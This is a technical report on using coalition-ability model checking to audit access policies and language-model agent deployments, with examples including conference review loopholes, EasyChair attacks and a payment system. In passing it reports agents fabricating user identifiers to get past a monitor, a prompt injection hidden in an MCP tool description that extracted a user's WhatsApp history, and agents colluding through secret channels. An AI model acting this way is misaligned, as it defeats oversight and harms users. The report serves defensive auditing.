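| a has submitted a review of p | any committee member | a, while reviewing p and before submitting |
| what a's review of p says | after a submits: a, and committee members who are not reviewing p or have submitted their own review | a, while reviewing p and before submitting |

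In symbols, the condition for reading a's review is

pcmember(user) ∧ submitted(p, a) ∧ (user = a ∨ (reviewer(p, user) → submitted(p, user)))

The last part is meant to stop reviewers from copying each other. A reviewer of the paper has to submit a review before reading anyone else's.

### How the coalition learns

AcPeg tracks what the coalition knows about each variable, so it can distinguish learning a secret from erasing it. When one member reads a variable, the whole coalition knows its initial and current values. When a member overwrites a variable that nobody has read, the coalition knows the new value but not the old one.

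This gives seven possibilities for each variable. The coalition may know nothing about it (one case), only its current value (two cases), or both values (four cases). The tool starts from the situations in which the coalition knows it has reached its goal and works backwards, much like the search through belief sets. If it reaches the coalition's initial situation, it returns a strategy, a list of reads and writes that can branch on what the coalition has read.

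These summaries are much more compact than belief sets. Five variables give 32 states and more than four billion non-empty sets of states, but only 7⁵ = 16,807 RW knowledge states. However, RW treats each variable separately, so it cannot represent knowing that x and y differ without knowing the value of either.

### Two kinds of question

Zhang, Ryan and Guelev (2008) point out in *Synthesising verified access control systems through model checking* that a policy can also be too strict, leaving users without the permissions they need for legitimate work. The tool therefore has two modes.

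The assessing mode tests whether legitimate users can reach their goals. It looks for a strategy that works whatever states the system enters along the way. The intrusion-detection mode uses a weaker kind of strategy, in which the agents may guess values they cannot read. Under this mode, the Payer alone would count as a threat to the one-try account, because its guess might be right. Both choices are cautious, since a firm shouldn't rely on its staff guessing correctly or assume that an intruder won't guess.

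An operator who has separated some agents to prevent harm could use the first mode to check that the others can still do their jobs. Once a policy passes, the tool can export it to XACML, a standard format for access rules, so developers can build the system from the policy they checked.

### The reviewer who resigned

Ryan and colleagues used the tool to check whether, under the conference policy, a reviewer could read a colleague's review of a paper and then, with the chair's help, submit one of their own. The tool returned two strategies.

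In one of them, the reviewer resigns from the paper and then reads the colleague's review, which the policy permits because its rule against reading other reviews covers only current reviewers. The chair then assigns the paper to the same person again and that person submits a review, which the policy also permits.

The other strategy is harmless, since the reviewer submits a review before reading the colleague's, as the policy intends. It appears because the query did not require the reviewer's own review to be still unsubmitted when the reviewer read the colleague's. Koleini (2011) added this requirement to a later version of the query in *Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Access Control Systems*.

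To repair the policy, Ryan and colleagues let people read reviews only if they are currently reviewing at least one paper. After this change, the tool found only the harmless strategy. But the repair works only if the reviewer has just one paper. Someone with two could resign from the first, still qualify through the second, and read the review as before. A safer rule would record the resignation and stop the chair from assigning the paper to that person again.

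The next table shows how long the tool took on a laptop with 512 MB of memory.

| Papers | People | Variables | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 155 MB | 0.9 s |
| 3 | 5 | 55 | 156 MB | 2.8 s |
| 4 | 6 | 84 | 159 MB | 7.0 s |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 162 MB | 54.6 s |
| 5 | 10 | 170 | 169 MB | 141.7 s |
| 6 | 10 | 200 | 171 MB | 210.2 s |

The largest model has 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰, and took three and a half minutes to check. The tool stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams and starts with a simplified model that leaves out variables unlikely to matter. Even so, adding two people to the model with four papers and six people made the check almost eight times slower.

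Real conferences have hundreds of papers, but Ryan and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that a flaw in the rules will show up with only a few papers and people. This is plausible for rules that treat everyone in the same role alike, but finding no flaw with six papers does not prove that there is none with six hundred.

### Openings that innocent users create

The chair in this example does not have to collude with the reviewer. Chairs reassign papers as an ordinary part of their job, so the reviewer could wait for that to happen.

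A similar problem existed in EasyChair, a widely used conference website. Qunoo and Ryan, in *Modelling Dynamic Access Control Policies for Web-based Collaborative Systems*, describe how an author, Eve, could review her own paper. The chair assigns the paper to Bob, who cannot see who wrote it. Bob asks Eve to write the review because he knows she is a good researcher in the field. Eve, the only one acting wrongly, accepts and writes the review, which Bob submits.

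The formula ⟨⟨Eve⟩⟩F bad is false here, since Bob might never ask her. A check that treats everyone else as Eve's opponent would therefore not flag her. Adding Bob and the chair to the coalition makes the formula true, but it assumes that they would share with Eve everything they can read. Innocent users' actions can help Eve, but these users don't pass on their secrets or time their actions to suit her.

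Guelev and colleagues consider intruders who act in parallel with legitimate users and exploit the temporary opportunities those users create. They argue that the question remains decidable in this case. The number of groups such a check flags depends on what one assumes about the legitimate users. If they might do anything the policy permits at any time, the check comes close to testing whether some run reaches the bad outcome, which does little to identify who is dangerous.

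Qunoo and Ryan also describe two other attacks. One person could write two of a paper's reviews by accepting requests from two reviewers, and a chair could submit a review in another member's name without anyone noticing. All three attacks worked on the live EasyChair site on 1 September 2009. Qunoo and Ryan noticed the problems while using the site and then reproduced them in a model with 49 actions, so the attacks are evidence that such flaws occur in practice, but not that a model checker found them.

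Their suggested repairs show why the check is worth repeating after each change. To stop Eve from reviewing her own paper, they propose testing whether the person invited is one of its authors. But the condition they print tests the person who sends the invitation. Bob is not an author, so he could still invite Eve under the printed rule.

RW could not have represented EasyChair properly, because each write in RW changes only one variable. When Eve accepts Bob's request, for example, the site records in a single step that she has decided and that she is now a reviewer. Qunoo later built a tool that automatically checks policies with such compound actions (*Modelling and verifying dynamic access control policies using knowledge-based model checking*, 2012).

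### Secrets that users can work out

Koleini built another successor to RW, called PoliVer, which also allows compound actions. It searches over states of the system instead of states of knowledge, then checks whether the attackers would have known enough to choose each step or would have had to guess. This is faster, but users in PoliVer know only what they can currently read, whereas a coalition in RW also remembers what it has read before.

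Neither RW nor PoliVer can detect a leak when users work out a secret from information they are allowed to read. Suppose Alice is on the committee and has also submitted a paper. The system shows her how many papers each reviewer has and lists all of them except her own. If Bob has five papers and she can see only four, he must be reviewing hers. Both tools report no leak, because Alice never gets permission to read who her reviewer is.

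*Model Checking Agent Knowledge in Dynamic Access Control Policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2013) solves this by using the standard account of knowledge, so Alice also knows whatever follows from her information. Her information is the values she is currently allowed to read, and the model removes a value when her permission ends. If Alice is meant to remember that value, the modeller has to add the memory separately.

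Their logic adds individual knowledge to CTL and has no operator for coalitions. It can establish whether any permitted sequence of actions lets Alice identify her reviewer, but not which users could ensure that she does. It also lacks distributed knowledge, though an auditor could work around that gap by adding an imaginary user, like Dima and colleagues' virtual supervisor, who can read whatever any coalition member can read.

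Reasoning about knowledge in this way makes the model much larger, so Koleini and colleagues start with a simplified version and add detail only where necessary:

1. Keep the variables that the property mentions and hide all the others. The simplified model allows everything that can happen in the full one, and possibly more.
2. Check the property. If it holds in the simplified model, it also holds in the full one.
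3. If it fails, test whether the counterexample can occur in the full model. If so, the flaw is real.
4. Otherwise, bring back enough hidden variables to rule out this counterexample, and check again.

The procedure always ends, because in the worst case it brings back every variable.

Step 2 is not valid for properties such as "Alice never finds out who her reviewer is". Hiding variables can make Alice appear to know less than she does, so the property may hold in the simplified model but fail in the full one. For these properties, the user has to choose which of Alice's hidden variables to restore, and continue until a real counterexample appears or none of her variables remain hidden.

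On the conference example, this method found the leak in 148 seconds, compared with 6,577 seconds on the full model. It took 174 seconds, compared with 6,546 on the full model, to check whether Alice can always identify her reviewer once the chair has assigned all the papers.

### Why these checks were feasible

Conference systems suit this method because their software blocks any action the policy forbids, so the policy already specifies most of the arena. NIST, the US standards institute, has published guidance on applying model checking to access policies. Software also enforces the rules in agent deployments, to the extent that agents act only through tools and accounts whose permissions a server enforces.

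The users in these models also fall into a few roles, and each question concerns only a few facts, so a small model can be informative and hiding most of the variables works. A deployment with many copies of the same agent has a similar structure.

The models process one request at a time, as a server with a queue would, so they miss conflicts between simultaneous requests. In Koleini's example, two reviewers each appoint Tom to help with the same paper at the same moment. A rule allows him to be appointed only once, but both requests pass because neither appointment has been recorded yet. Koleini leaves such cases to locks in the software. Agents that work in parallel need the same protection, or the arena has to include simultaneous actions.

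Agent deployments differ from these systems most in how information spreads. RW and PoliVer are fast because users learn things only by opening a field that the policy lists. Language-model agents read emails, documents and one another's messages, and can draw conclusions from them that no field contains. Such agents routinely make inferences like Alice's discovery about Bob, which was a special case in the conference system.

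## Turning a deployment of language-model agents into a model

Before running any of these checks on language-model agents, an auditor has to write an arena for them. The deployment's settings already contain much of the information needed. These agents usually act through tools, which are programs that read data or change something, and a server controls which agent may call which tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting an agent to its tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another.

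*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a financial planner that uses both. A host agent receives a request to invest $1,000, a data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent makes the investment through a bank's tool. The paper's model includes a registry of what each agent and tool can do, which is a good starting point for listing actions.

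The auditor can take most parts of the arena from four places:

- An agent's actions come from its tool permissions.
- Its observations come from the data, shared memory and messages it can read.
- The transitions come from what the tools do when an agent calls them.
- The bad outcome comes from a written requirement.

### A deployment with five agents

Suppose a firm splits the key to its payment system into two shares whose XOR is the key. One share arrives in the finance mailbox and the other is in a document store. A wrong key locks the account. If the modeller shortens the shares to single bits x and y, the setup is the one-try version of the transfer example with two extra agents.

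| Agent | What it can reach | Actions in the arena | Bits it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | the finance mailbox | wait | x |
| Files | the document store | wait | y |
| Pay | the payment tool | wait, submit 0, submit 1 | none |
| Report | a shared memory that holds copies of all emails | wait | x |
| Desk | customer chats, and a payment queue that a script submits automatically | wait, submit 0, submit 1 | none |

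Mail, Files and Pay play the roles of Reader X, Reader Y and the Payer. The rows for Report and Desk are easy to get wrong. Report has no permission to open the mailbox, but it can read the same emails in the shared memory. Desk has no permission to use the payment tool, but the script submits whatever Desk puts in the queue.

Allegrini and colleagues warn of a similar problem with delegation, where an agent without access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has it. If Pay decided whether to submit each queued payment, Desk would need Pay's cooperation, so the table should not give Desk the two submit actions. Here the script makes no such decision, so Desk can submit a key without Pay's cooperation.

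The modeller can write the transitions as rules instead of listing every state. In the succinct format that He and colleagues use, the modeller names the yes-or-no variables, specifies which of them each agent can see, and gives formulas for the starting values, the legal actions and the next values. This deployment needs four variables. A prime marks a variable's value after the next step:

- x′ = x and y′ = y
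- paid′ = paid, or (not locked, and somebody submits the right key, and nobody submits a wrong one)
- locked′ = locked, or (not paid, and somebody submits a wrong key)

At the start, "paid" and "locked" are false and the bits can have any values. All five agents can see "paid" and "locked". The rules allow 12 states, because each of the four combinations of bits can occur with the account open, paid out or locked.

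If agents outside the coalition wait, a group can force the transfer exactly when it includes Files, at least one of Mail and Report, and at least one of Pay and Desk. Of the 31 possible groups, 9 are harmful, including four minimal harmful coalitions of three agents each. An auditor who copied only the permission lists would miss the shared memory and the queue. The check would find only one minimal harmful coalition, consisting of Mail, Files and Pay, and would wrongly clear five of the nine harmful groups. The firm might then isolate Mail and believe it had solved the problem, but Report, Files and Pay could still empty the account.

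### Leaving out the language model

Coalition members may take any action their permissions allow, in any order. This covers whatever a language model does, so the arena does not describe the models themselves. AgentVerify, a tool covered by the review *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, likewise treats the language model as a component that may produce any available output.

This also keeps the arena small. According to the review, a language model can choose among about 100,000 tokens, or fragments of text, at every step, which makes an exhaustive check of its output infeasible. The steps in an arena are tool calls, and Pay has only three actions to choose from.

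Only a limit enforced by software removes an action from the arena; an instruction in an agent's prompt, such as "never pay without an invoice", does not. The modeller must also let agents submit values they have never read. In one study that the review describes, a monitor blocked agents' unsafe actions, and the agents then made up user identifiers to get past authentication. Pay should therefore be able to submit 0 or 1 whether or not it knows the key. If an agent can run code, its actions include everything the computer account running that code is allowed to do, which may be far more than its listed tools can do.

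Agents outside the coalition need to be modelled differently from its members. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad requires the coalition to succeed whatever the outsiders do. If Desk is an outsider and may submit any key, it can lock the account in the first step, so Mail, Files and Pay cannot force the transfer. If every outsider may take every permitted action, only three groups still count as harmful, all of which include Pay and Desk. The audit would clear the other six because an outsider could block their plan, even if none would do so in practice.

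A cautious auditor therefore restricts outsiders to their ordinary routine, which in this deployment is to wait. If an outsider's routine would help the coalition, for example when a conference chair reassigns a paper, the arena should include that routine too. The search for minimal harmful coalitions still works, because an agent that joins a coalition can keep following its routine.

The modeller should also assume that the payment tool works. If the arena allows the tool to fail every time, no group can force a transfer, so every group passes the check. The rules can still include a safeguard that always operates, such as the lock after a wrong key.

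### Which simplifications are safe

A model of a real deployment has to leave things out. When checking ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad, some simplifications can only overstate a coalition's abilities, while others can hide a real danger.

| Simplification | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Giving a member an action or observation it may not have | false alarm |
| Assuming that members remember everything they have seen | false alarm |
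| Assuming that an unreliable tool always works | false alarm |
| Assuming that outsiders do not resist | false alarm |
| Giving a secret fewer possible values | false alarm |
| Leaving out an effect of a member's tool | missed danger |
| Leaving out a channel that brings outside information to a member | missed danger |
| Leaving out a copy of an agent | missed danger |
| Giving outsiders or the environment extra ways to interfere | missed danger |

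Any plan that works for the coalition still works if it has extra actions and observations, because the coalition can ignore them. This does not hold if the plan must also keep somebody from gaining knowledge or an ability, as in the "terrorist fraud".

Shortening a secret is safe because the coalition's plan has to work for fewer values, but it can produce false alarms. Suppose the account locks after three wrong keys. In an arena with one-bit shares, there are only two possible keys, so Pay can try both and succeed alone. Two-bit shares remove this false alarm because there are then four possible keys and Pay has only three attempts. The modeller doesn't need to include the full length of the real key.

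The model can leave out channels between members of the coalition, because pooled ability already assumes a perfect channel between them. It makes no difference whether they communicate by email, through a shared file or by a hidden code. But it is dangerous to omit channels that bring in information from elsewhere, such as the shared memory through which Report sees the emails.

Copies of an agent matter even when they have the same permissions and see the same data, because an arena with only one copy can miss outcomes that several copies could force. Suppose the payment system responded to a wrong key by locking the sender's credentials instead of the account. Two copies of Pay with separate credentials could then force the transfer without seeing either share, because one could submit 0 and the other 1.

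Tool effects are probably the hardest part to get right. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on them. ChainCaps is a program that sits between agents and their tools and labels each piece of data with the places it may go. When an agent combines data, the result may go only to places allowed for every piece. A summary of confidential salaries and public news can therefore appear on an employee's screen but not in an outgoing email, even if the agent is allowed to read both sources and send emails.

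In tests on 82 tasks with five language models, ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate to at most 4.8%, from a range of 25% to 68% depending on the model. But it relies on written descriptions of what each tool does. In a separate comparison, it blocked every attack when experts had written the descriptions and only 27.3% when the descriptions were naive. The model checkers in this report depend on the same kind of information, and a better algorithm can't make up for tool effects missing from the descriptions.

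ChainCaps also assumes that anything an agent has read may influence anything it later writes. Without this assumption, the share of attacks it blocked fell by 7 percentage points. A modeller can build the same assumption into an arena by treating everything that enters an agent's context, including tool results and forwarded messages, as an observation that the agent remembers.

A tool that another company runs may need its own row in the table, since that company receives what agents send to the tool and controls what it returns. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a tool advertised as a "Fact of the Day" service could extract a user's entire WhatsApp history, because the language model followed instructions hidden in the tool's description. A modeller who relied on the tool's name would have listed no harmful effects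 for it.

Replaying the running deployment's logs in the arena is one way to find omissions. If an agent did something the rules do not allow, or responded to information it supposedly could not see, the arena is missing something. A replay without such mismatches doesn't prove that the arena is complete, because the logs contain only what has already happened.

### From a written requirement to a formula

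"The agents must not be able to make an unauthorised transfer" can mean that no agent can make one alone, or that the agents cannot make one together. In the deployment with five agents, the first statement is true and the second is false, so an auditor who chose the first reading would wrongly approve the system.

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, include this kind of ambiguity in a collection of 1,100 requirements with matching ATL or ATL\* formulas. Two experts wrote the examples and three reviewers checked them. Where a sentence could refer to each agent separately or to all of them together, the collection gives both formulas. Other examples test whether a language model can fill in omitted words. In one of them, a drone can guarantee its eventual return to base, and the sentence ends with "and the rover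 can too". This should become

⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩F at_base ∧ ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩F at_base

and not a formula about the two acting as a coalition.

The best small model that Aruta and colleagues trained on these examples produced a correct formula in 84% of cases. The best commercial model, given only a few examples in its prompt, did so in 86%. Another language model graded the formulas, chosen because its verdicts agreed best with those of human experts. A firm can run the small model on its own computers and so keep its requirements private.

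A correct formula can still give the wrong verdict if the checker defines ability differently. Aruta and colleagues let strategies depend on the full state, which would make Pay look dangerous by itself. The auditor has to choose a checker that lets the coalition's strategies depend only on its pooled observations.

An audit for dangerous groups can avoid most of the translation problem, because it checks the same formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad, for different coalitions. The auditor only has to define "bad", but this can also be difficult. If an unauthorised transfer is one that no manager has approved, the arena needs a variable for approval and a rule for who can change it. Suppose "bad" means "paid and not marked as approved", and Desk can mark payments as approved. A coalition that includes Desk could then empty the account without making "bad" true.

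Asking a language model to write the whole arena is riskier. The closest evidence in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* concerns PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems to a computer. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o (2024) wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its descriptions had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. The review rates the certainty of these figures as "Very Low", meaning further studies would probably give substantially different ones. Current models may do much better.

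The pattern still matters, because a description with valid syntax but the wrong meaning will run without an error and give a result about a different system. Asking the user about unclear points can help. The review cites a tool for translating requirements into temporal logic whose accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.11% when it did this. The review also recommends that teams version-control, test and peer-review their specifications, as they would with code.

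### When to check again

A verdict applies to the deployment as it was when the auditor wrote the arena. With MCP, agents can discover new tools while running, and a tool's definition can change after a user has approved it. Acharya and Gupta describe servers that add capabilities gradually over several sessions, or go back to an older version with known weaknesses. They also cite a survey of more than 177,000 tools, in which the share that can change something, rather than only read data, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

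Not every change calls for a complete new search. If outsiders keep to routines that do not affect the coalition, earlier verdicts still settle many cases:

- **An agent gains an action or an observation.** The auditor has to recheck only the maximal harmless coalitions that include this agent. If they are still harmless, so is every other group that was harmless before.
- **A new agent or copy joins.** The auditor adds it to each maximal harmless coalition in turn and checks the result.
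- **An agent loses an action or an observation.** No harmless group can become harmful, so no new check is necessary, except to see whether a harmful group has become harmless.
- **A shared rule changes.** If the payment system starts to allow a second attempt, for example, any verdict may change, and the auditor has to start again.
- **The firm replaces a language model.** The arena already allows the new model every permitted action, so the verdicts stand, unless the new model also brings new tools or changes an outsider's routine.

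The deployment with five agents has three maximal harmless coalitions: everyone except Files, everyone except Mail and Report, and everyone except Pay and Desk. Suppose the firm lets Report read the document store. Only two of these coalitions include Report, so two checks are enough to test the change. Mail, Files and Report are still harmless together because they can't submit a key. Mail, Report, Pay and Desk are now harmful together, and dropping unnecessary members shows that Report needs only Pay or Desk to empty the account. The change therefore reduces the number of agents required from three to two.

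Spera gives a similar shortcut for the simpler model in which sets of capabilities unlock others. When somebody adds a rule, a program tests whether the group can meet all the rule's preconditions. If it can't, the closure stays the same. Otherwise, the program adds the newly unlocked capabilities and computes the closure again.

If agents can start copies of themselves or connect to new tools without permission, a check after each change may come too late. The operator has to either block such changes until the check has finished or include the possible copies and tools in the arena from the start.

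### What researchers have built so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of a real deployment of language-model agents that computes which groups could force a harmful outcome by pooling their observations. The algorithms for this exist, as do methods for modelling agents and their tools.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, by Dantas and colleagues, provides the most systematic evidence for this gap. It reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing what language-model agents may do. None evaluated ATL or another logic of coalition ability. Two studied multi-agent systems, but both reduced the system to a single automaton, which can show what might happen but not which agents could make it happen. The review is not exhaustive, as a repeated search in September 2026 found 11 relevant papers that it did not include, among them the translation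 study by Aruta, Improta and colleagues.

The review describes ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall as undecidable, and calls this the realistic case for language-model agents because they cannot see each other's reasoning. The undecidability result covers coalitions whose members each act on their own observations. It does not apply to pooled ability, which is decidable because the coalition acts as a single player.

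The review also objects that checks before deployment need a finite workflow fixed in advance, while most agents make up their plans as they go. An arena needs a finite list of what each agent may do and see, but it doesn't need the agents' plans, because the algorithm considers every order in which they could act. The objection does apply to agents whose permissions or tools can grow without limit.

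Some of the work of building an arena can probably be automated. AgentProof, another tool in the review, extracts workflow graphs from software written in four popular frameworks for building agents. It can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, and in a test on 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy about human approval. However, it handles only single-agent workflows and does not check what outcomes a group could force.

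Other research covers different parts of the problem. Spera's criterion for coalitions is the closest to such an audit, but it leaves out observations. Allegrini and colleagues define 30 properties for systems that use MCP and A2A, such as "every request eventually gets a response", but the temporal logics they use cannot express what a particular group can force. The strategy search by Aruta and colleagues starts from arenas that someone has already written. *ATL\*AS* (2025), by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, presents a new model checker for the strategic abilities of agents in general. *Colosseum* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents, but it measures whether they collude in experiments, not what they could force.

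## What a verdict does and does not establish

A negative verdict from a model checker establishes that a group has no plan that is certain to succeed in the arena. Even if the arena is accurate, the group may still cause the harm by luck, or because outsiders who could stop it don't. A positive verdict establishes that the group has such a plan, but not that the agents would carry it out.

### Succeeding by luck

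In the one-try account, the Payer cannot force the transfer on its own, but if the bits are random, it gets the money out half the time. Probabilistic ATL (PATL), an extension of ATL, can express such probabilities. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥d F bad means that coalition A has a strategy that brings about the bad outcome with probability at least d, whatever the outsiders do.

To check such a formula, a program needs the probability of every transition. For the account, the modeller can add a starting state from which the environment draws the two bits. The table shows the highest chance of success for each coalition that includes the Payer. In the last column, x is still random, but y is 1 in 90% of cases, perhaps because somebody generated it carelessly.

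| Coalition | Both bits fair | y is usually 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | 50% | 50% |
| Reader Y, Payer | 50% | 50% |
| Reader X, Payer | 50% | 90% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

Reader X sees x, and the Payer can guess that y is 1, so the pair succeeds nine times out of ten. The ordinary check clears this pair because the plan can fail. If the threshold is an 80% chance of success, the pair is a minimal harmful coalition. The search for such coalitions works for any fixed threshold, because adding a member to a group that pools its observations never lowers its chance of success.

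The random draw has to be part of the arena. If the auditor instead lists four starting states and requires a strategy that meets the threshold from each, the model omits the fact that y is usually 1. Reader X and the Payer can then guarantee at most 50%, by tossing a coin.

The right threshold depends on the size of the deployment. Suppose a Payer gets one try at each of 1,000 accounts with random ten-bit keys. Its chance of getting into any given account is 1 in 1,024, but its chance of getting into at least one is 62%. Shortening keys in the model can make a lucky guess look far too likely. If the modeller replaces a 128-bit key with a single bit, the Payer appears to have a 50% chance of guessing it, when the real chance is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A shortened key is fine for checking what a group can force, but the auditor should calculate the chance of a lucky guess from the real length.

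Estimated probabilities can also be slightly wrong. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two companies that share a river. Each company can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality is equally likely to become high or low, so each company can ensure high quality in the next step with probability at least 0.5. If the true probability of high quality in that case is 0.45, neither company can guarantee 0.5. The paper's method checks whether a formula holds for all probabilities within a chosen distance of the estimates, so an auditor could use it to test whether a group stays below the threshold across that range.

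### What a computer can still decide

Pooled ability is decidable because a coalition has only finitely many belief sets. A belief set is not enough when probabilities matter. Reader X and the Payer have the same belief set whether y is fair or biased, but their chance of success is 50% if y is fair and 90% if it is biased. A program would have to track how likely each state is, and there may be infinitely many combinations of these probabilities if the coalition keeps receiving unreliable clues.

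Huang, Su and Zhang found that model checking is undecidable in general for a probabilistic version of ATL\*, even for formulas about a single group (*Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic of Incomplete Information and Synchronous Perfect Recall*). Their logic defines a group's ability through distributed knowledge, as Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues point out (*Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, 2024). With probabilities, merging the members into one player therefore no longer makes the question decidable.

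An auditor can avoid this by limiting the number of steps. That leaves finitely many histories to plan for, so a program can compute the highest probability the group can guarantee. This is enough for the one-try account, where nothing happens after the draw and one submission.

Another way is to limit memory. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) proves that checking PATL is Δ₂ᴾ-complete if the coalition uses memoryless strategies without random choices. In the worst case, this is no harder than checking ordinary ATL, which has no probabilities, with the same kind of strategy. The program again guesses a strategy and checks it, this time by computing probabilities.

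A program cannot guess a randomised strategy in this way, because there are infinitely many. The 2024 paper shows that a program can still check PATL with such strategies in exponential time. Random choices can make up for a lack of memory. In the retry version, a Payer with no memory that always submits the same digit succeeds half the time, but one that tosses a coin before each attempt eventually succeeds with probability 1.

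Berthon and Katoen's method allows a fixed amount of memory, which can hold more useful information than a record of the last few observations. However, its main results for coalitions cover only strategies without random choices, so it could miss a group that needs such choices to force the harmful outcome.

Random choices also raise the question of whether the members can toss a coin together. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that have to get an object past a sliding door. In each round, an opponent opens either the left or the right side, and each robot pushes the object left or right. If both push towards the open side, the object goes through. If both push towards the closed side, they can try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

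With a shared secret coin, the robots always push the same way. Each round has a 1/2 chance of success and no risk of breakage, so they eventually succeed with probability 1. If each robot tosses its own coin, a round succeeds with probability 1/4, changes nothing with probability 1/4, and breaks the object with probability 1/2. Their overall chance of success, v, satisfies v = 1/4 + v/4, so v is 1/3. Brice and colleagues report that no plan without a shared coin can guarantee more.

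Pooled ability includes shared randomness, because a virtual supervisor can toss the coin and tell both robots which way to push. This assumption is cautious for an audit and common in existing tools. The model checker PRISM-games, for example, treats a coalition as a single player.

### Outsiders who could refuse but never do

A group may pass the check only because an outsider could block its plan. Suppose the bank adds an Approver to the one-try account. A correct submission now moves the money only if the Approver accepts it, and a refusal locks the account. The two Readers and the Payer can no longer force the transfer, so the only minimal harmful coalition has four members. But if the Approver accepts every request, the original three can still empty the account.

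As with Desk in the five-agent deployment, the remedy is to add the outsider's routine to the arena. If the Approver accepts everything, the group of three fails the check. If it accepts 98% of requests at random, the modeller can use that probability, and the group succeeds with probability 0.98. Logs are an imperfect guide, however, because most logged requests are legitimate. The Approver might be more suspicious of an unusual transfer, or the other agents might persuade it to accept one.

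The robots' chances also depend heavily on the outsider. Without a shared coin, they can guarantee only a one-in-three chance of success against an outsider who may know their plan. But if the door follows a fixed random routine that sometimes opens the left side, both robots can push left every round and succeed with probability 1.

Some logics let the user state such assumptions in the formula. Bulling and Jamroga studied what agents can probably enforce given assumptions about their opponents' strategies. Schnoor's *Quantified Epistemic and Probabilistic ATL* offers a more flexible language for describing how agents outside a coalition behave.

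An auditor who isn't sure how the Approver behaves can run the check twice, once with an Approver that may refuse and once with one that always accepts. If the verdict changes, the deployment's safety depends on the Approver, and the operator needs to test whether it refuses bad requests.

### Inability and prevention

Even if a group cannot force an outcome, others may be unable to prevent it. In the one-try account, the Payer cannot force the transfer, but the two Readers can only wait, so they cannot stop a lucky guess. The Readers cannot force the transfer either, but the Payer cannot be sure of preventing it.

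In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang uses the game of matching pennies to prove that inability and prevention differ. Two players show heads or tails at the same moment. Player 1 cannot force a match, but player 2 cannot prevent one either, because neither knows which side the other will show. The gap arises here because both players choose at once, while in the account it arises because the bits are hidden.

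*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes four cases: a group can force only an outcome, only its opposite, both or neither. Wang's logic covers single steps by players who see the whole state, but the same four cases occur for pooled ability in the transfer example.

| Coalition | Can force the transfer | Can force that it never happens | Wang's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, either version | yes | yes | full control |
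| Payer, retry version | yes | no | positive determination |
| Payer, one-try version, if it may also wait | no | yes | adverse determination |
| Payer, one-try version | no | no | full inability |

Wang suggests that a secure container for an AI system may need to guarantee full inability over critical safety variables, because a system that can guarantee that no breach occurs might use this power as leverage. But in the one-try account, this criterion favours the more dangerous design. A Payer that has to guess meets the criterion, yet it empties the account half the time. A Payer that may wait fails the criterion because it can guarantee that no breach occurs by leaving the account alone.

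An operator who wants assurance that somebody can stop the harm has to check that separately. The formula ⟨⟨Approver⟩⟩G ¬bad, where G means "always" and ¬ means "not", is true if the Approver can keep the money in the account forever. In that case, no group without the Approver can force the transfer, and nobody can make it happen by luck as long as the Approver follows its plan. Here, the formula is true because the Approver can refuse every request, although this would also block legitimate payments. The Approver has this ability even if it accepts every request in practice. To rule out the harm however the agents behave, the operator has to check that no run reaches the bad outcome.

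### When all the agents together can do harm

Wang also proves that if every combination of actions has a single result, all the agents together can force anything that could happen in the next step. A firm that lets its agents make payments will therefore usually find that, together, they can make a wrong one. One could object that an operator learns nothing from a check that flags almost every useful system.

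This objection is fair when the verdict is only a "yes" for the coalition of all agents, but the minimal harmful coalitions are much more informative. The operator can use them to see whether to limit the Payer's attempts, as in the retry version, or to isolate one of the agents, as in the one-try version. In the five-agent deployment, all four minimal harmful coalitions include Files, so the document store is an obvious place to start.

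The size of these coalitions is a good measure of safety only if the agents are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each of three agents has a 1% chance of following a malicious instruction. If they fail independently, all three will follow it in one case in a million. If they are copies of one language model and have read the same malicious email, all three might follow it in 1% of cases. An operator should therefore also check whether the agents run on different models and read different material.

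### Testing whether agents collude

An ability check can't estimate how likely agents are to misbehave, so researchers study that likelihood by experiment. *Colosseum* (first released in February 2026) gives teams of language-model agents a shared task, such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software tickets or scheduling meetings. The agents exchange messages and then act. Every outcome has a known score, so the researchers can calculate each agent's *regret*, which is how much more it could have scored if it had chosen differently and the others had not.

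In the main experiment, two agents also get a secret channel. The researchers measure whether the pair gains an advantage, meaning its average regret falls relative to the other agents'. A separate language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table compares 19 models with a control group that had no secret channel.

| Change from the control group | Secret channel only | Also told to maximise their joint reward |
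|---|---|---|
| The pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

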